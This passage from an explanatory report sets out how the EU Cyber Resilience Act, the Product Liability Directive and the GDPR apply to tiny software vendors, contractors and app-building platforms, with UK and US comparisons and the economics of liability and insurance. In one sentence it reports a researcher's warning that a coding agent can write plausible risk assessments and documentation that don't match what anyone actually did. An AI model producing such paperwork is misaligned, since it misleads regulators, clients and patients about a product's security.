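The CRA puts most of its duties on the *manufacturer*, the person or firm that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, even for free. Suppose a contractor installs a vaccination-reminder program on a French clinic's computers after December 2027. Before delivery, the contractor must:

- assess the program's security risks and design it to deal with them
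- check the outside packages it contains
- remove known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit in practice
- write technical documentation, including a list of components
- sign a declaration that the program meets the requirements, and add the CE mark that many products sold in Europe carry

After delivery, the contractor must fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates for at least five years, unless the clinic is likely to stop using the program sooner. The contractor must also give the clinic a way to report flaws that doesn't rely only on a chatbot.

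According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), the program must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, but not of all vulnerabilities. That requirement alone could reward a maker who never looks for flaws, but the CRA also requires regular testing and protection against unauthorised access. A program with the calendar page's flaw would therefore break the rules even if its maker didn't know about it.

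The five-year duty addresses the contractor's main weakness, which is moving on to the next job, but it requires a lot of work. A contractor who delivers one program a month has 60 under support after five years. If each takes two hours of upkeep a month, the total is 120 hours, or about three working weeks a month.

The CRA lets manufacturers assess most products themselves. It requires stricter checks for listed categories, such as smart door locks and baby monitors, but a reminder program would not fall into any of them. The contractor's declaration is therefore an attestation, like the American form that vendors used to sign, except that a false declaration can lead to a fine.

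Carolin Kemper, a German lawyer and researcher, warns in *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025) that a coding agent can write the risk assessment and documentation as easily as the program, producing plausible paperwork that doesn't match what anybody did. The contractor also has little official help in deciding what is secure enough. Following an approved European standard creates a legal presumption that a product complies with the CRA, but the EU had not approved any such standards by late July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The first two general standards were due by the end of October.

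### Which of the three producers the CRA covers

The booking firm's system is probably outside the CRA because the clinics use it in a browser. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) counted offering software for remote access as supplying a copy. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final version counts software as supplied only if customers receive it and can run it on their side. The EU's NIS 2 directive covers cloud services, but generally only those from medium-sized or larger firms, so a two-person firm with a hosted product is probably covered by neither law.

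That changes if the firm adds a phone app for patients. The app is a product, and the EU's CRA also covers any remote processing that the manufacturer developed and the app needs to work. The server and its database would then come under the CRA, and so would the missing access check if the app used the same code. The firm could avoid this by dropping the app.

This gap may do less harm than it seems to. Hosted software is the easiest kind to fix, so a law that encourages vendors to host may improve security. But hosting doesn't help anyone find flaws, and the CRA doesn't require the booking firm to look for them.

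The CRA covers the contractor if the program runs on the clinic's own machines, but probably not if the contractor hosts it and the clinic opens it in a browser. For a *tailor-made* product, the contractor and a business customer can agree to waive some requirements. The CRA's introduction describes this exception broadly, but the European Commission's FAQ limits it to two requirements, secure default settings and free security updates. The contractor could therefore charge for updates but not refuse to fix vulnerabilities. A booking system supplied to forty clinics with small changes for each would not count as tailor-made.

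The EU's Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a clinic that builds a tool for its own use, because the clinic doesn't place the tool on the market. If it sells the tool to another clinic, it becomes a manufacturer under the Act.

### Frequent changes

A product that undergoes a *substantial modification* counts as a new product and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. Ordinary security fixes don't count, but new features can. One example in the CRA is adding an input field to an application, because the manufacturer then has to check what people type into it.

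The booking firm in the earlier example made 1,250 changes a year. If it sold an installed product and one change in fifty were substantial, it would need 25 new assessments annually. It could avoid many of them by covering likely changes in its first risk assessment, and it wouldn't have to repeat tests on parts a change didn't affect. Even so, the duty is heavier for a vendor whose coding agents add features every week.

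### Who is the manufacturer of an app made on a building platform?

Suppose the partner who cannot program makes a phone app on Lovable and sells it to clinics under the firm's name. The CRA has no special rule for app-building platforms, but its general definition makes the firm the manufacturer, even though an AI wrote the code and the partner can't read it.

The platform is probably not the manufacturer, because it doesn't sell the app under its own name. Running an online marketplace or hosting code doesn't by itself make a company responsible. A reseller or platform that put its own brand on the app would become its manufacturer.

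The partner must also check the components the platform chose for him. The CRA suggests looking at a component's update history, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests, but he can do little of this without the programmer. If the platform leaves a database table open, he has the duty to notice. Lovable took a similar position on CVE-2025-48757.

### Reporting exploited vulnerabilities

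A manufacturer that learns an attacker has exploited a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared website. The manufacturer must also tell the affected users. Unlike most of the CRA, this duty covers products that were on sale before December 2027.

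The reporting duty wouldn't cover the receptionist's discovery, even if the CRA applied to the booking system, because it requires reliable evidence that someone malicious used the flaw. A firm that doesn't record who opened which appointment may never have that evidence, so poor records can reduce what it has to report.

cyberresilienceact.eu points out that the website did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability when it opened in September. A firm accused of reporting late would have to show from its own records when it found out.

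### Relief for very small firms

EU law defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. This is nearly the same group as tiny vendors. The CRA offers these firms, and usually those with up to 49 staff too, several concessions:

- Regulators cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline, though the later deadlines still count.
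- They can use a simplified form for their technical documentation.
- Assessment bodies must charge them lower fees.
- National incident-response teams must offer help with reporting.
- EU countries must, where appropriate, provide training, a contact point for questions and support with testing.

Regulators must also take a firm's size into account when they set a fine. None of the concessions reduces the security duties, so the contractor with 60 programs still has to maintain all 60. Support with testing may help such a contractor most, but how much is available will depend on the country.

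### Compensation after harm

The CRA lets regulators punish manufacturers, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by a flaw. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, manufacturers must pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not careless. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the defect can come from an update or the lack of one. Courts must consider security requirements when they decide whether a product was defective.

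The directive treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, so it covers the booking system that the CRA leaves out. It can also apply to an organisation that makes a product for its own use, so a clinic might have to compensate a patient injured by a tool it built itself.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. If an attacker deletes vaccination dates from the booking system, and a child misses a dose and falls ill, the family may have a claim. But a patient has no claim under this directive for the loss of privacy alone if a stranger reads their reason for visiting.

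Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, the patient could claim compensation from the clinic for misuse of their data. They could also claim from the vendor that handles the data for the clinic, if the vendor broke its own duties. For the calendar page, this older law matters more than either of the new ones.

The directive doesn't exempt very small software makers. Its one concession is that a larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its own product can agree with the firm not to seek reimbursement for compensation it has paid. An injured person can still sue the small firm directly. The directive doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

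### Britain and the United States

Britain's voluntary Software Security Code of Practice asks vendors for many of the same things as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), but no regulator enforces it and most micro businesses haven't heard of it. A British contractor that installs software for a clinic in France will still have to follow the CRA.

According to Kemper, the United States has no general cybersecurity law for products and relies instead on industry-specific rules, contracts and negligence law. Software companies often limit their liability by contract, typically by supplying the software "as is" and capping damages at the previous twelve months' fees. For a clinic that pays $100 a month, the cap is $1,200, about a quarter of the $5,000 that a breach costs each clinic in the earlier example. The cap doesn't bind patients, who never signed the contract, but a patient who sued would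 have to prove that the vendor was careless and that the leak caused real harm.

The table shows the position of each producer once the EU laws apply in full.

| | Booking system used in a browser | Contractor's program on a clinic's computers | Clinic's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: duties under the CRA | None, unless a phone app relies on it | Yes, with two possible waivers | None |
| EU: liability for injury without proof of carelessness | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
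| Britain: software security code | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not aimed at own use |
| US: general product-security law | None | None | None |

### Vendors that cannot pay

The economic argument for liability is that the party that can prevent harm most cheaply should pay for the harm. A firm that supplies booking software to forty clinics can add a missing access check in an afternoon, while the clinics can't see that it is missing.

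In the earlier example, a security review at the small-program price of $6,000 is worth buying because it saves the forty clinics an average of $250 each per year, or $10,000 in total. The firm will buy the review if it bears the loss itself, because it then gains the $10,000, but it gains little from paying for one if a contract makes the clinics bear the loss.

Cash machines provide some evidence that making providers liable for losses improves security. Ross Anderson wrote in a 2001 paper that American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a withdrawal, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Liability may have less effect on tiny software vendors, which are less likely than banks to be able to cover their customers' losses or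 to stay in business.

The booking firm may have only $20,000 in the bank. A breach costs the forty clinics $200,000 in total, so having to pay for one would take all the firm's money and close it. The review lowers the chance of a breach by five percentage points, which is then worth only $1,000 to the firm, less than the review costs. The firm would need at least $120,000 in assets for liability to give it a reason to buy the review. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay *judgment-proof*, and larger damages give it no more reason to prevent a breach.

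The calculation leaves out other things the partners could lose, such as their income and reputation. But a contractor who can start again next month under a new name has less to lose.

When a vendor closes down, its five years of support end too. The CRA requires a manufacturer that is closing to warn regulators and, as far as possible, its users. It encourages manufacturers to release the source code when support ends, but it doesn't make anyone take over support. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for people injured by a firm that has gone bankrupt, but doesn't require them to.

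### Insurance

Insurance can solve both problems, because the insurer has the money to pay and a reason to care about security. Suppose the $6,000 review cuts the booking firm's yearly chance of a breach from 8% to 3%, and its average yearly loss from $16,000 to $6,000. If an insurer charged exactly those average losses, the review would be worth buying, because the firm would pay $12,000 in total for the review and the insurance instead of $16,000 for insurance alone.

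The firm has no financial reason to buy the insurance. It has $20,000 to lose and an 8% chance of losing it each year, so going without cover costs it $1,600 a year on average, far less than the $12,000 premium. It would buy the insurance only if a clinic or a law required it. Passing on the premium would add $300 a year to each clinic's $1,200 bill, and some clinics would leave for a cheaper, uninsured vendor.

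The insurer must also be able to tell a careful vendor from a careless one, because if it charges both the same, the review doesn't lower the firm's premium. Insurers usually ask about the firm's own computers, such as whether staff use two-step logins and keep backups, and many became stricter after ransomware losses rose around 2020. As with certificates, insurers learn little from the answers about flaws in the software the firm sells.

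The free insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials is a mild version of the idea, but it doesn't seem to have attracted many very small firms. I know of no good evidence that insurance has led very small software makers to write safer code.

### Making platforms or buyers pay

A building platform has more money than its customers and can fix many of their flaws at once. In the earlier example, better defaults prevented 200 break-ins a year among 10,000 vendors. If each break-in costs $5,000, the defaults save $1 million a year, or $100 per vendor. A vendor has little reason to do much to save $100, but a platform that had to pay for the break-ins would have a reason to spend up to $1 million a year on prevention.

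A platform can't always know what access an application should allow, since some tables are meant to be public. A platform that had to pay for every leak might refuse medical applications, or charge so much that small vendors moved to a careless competitor. A narrower rule could make the platform pay only when its own default left the data open, and not when a customer overrode a block. The Product Liability Directive may already apply to a platform whose own faulty component causes an injury, but it wouldn't cover an ordinary data leak.

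Legal responsibility could also fall on buyers. The GDPR already requires a clinic to choose suppliers that protect patients' data properly, and the clinic can face fines and claims if it doesn't. This rule works better for large buyers, because few very small businesses check their suppliers. A small clinic has sensitive data to protect but nobody to judge a supplier's answers about security.

The CRA adds some pressure from public buyers, because EU countries must ensure that these buyers consider compliance when they buy software the act covers. From December 2027, a public hospital in France will have to consider whether the contractor's installed program meets the requirements. The rule won't apply to the booking system as long as people use it only in a browser.
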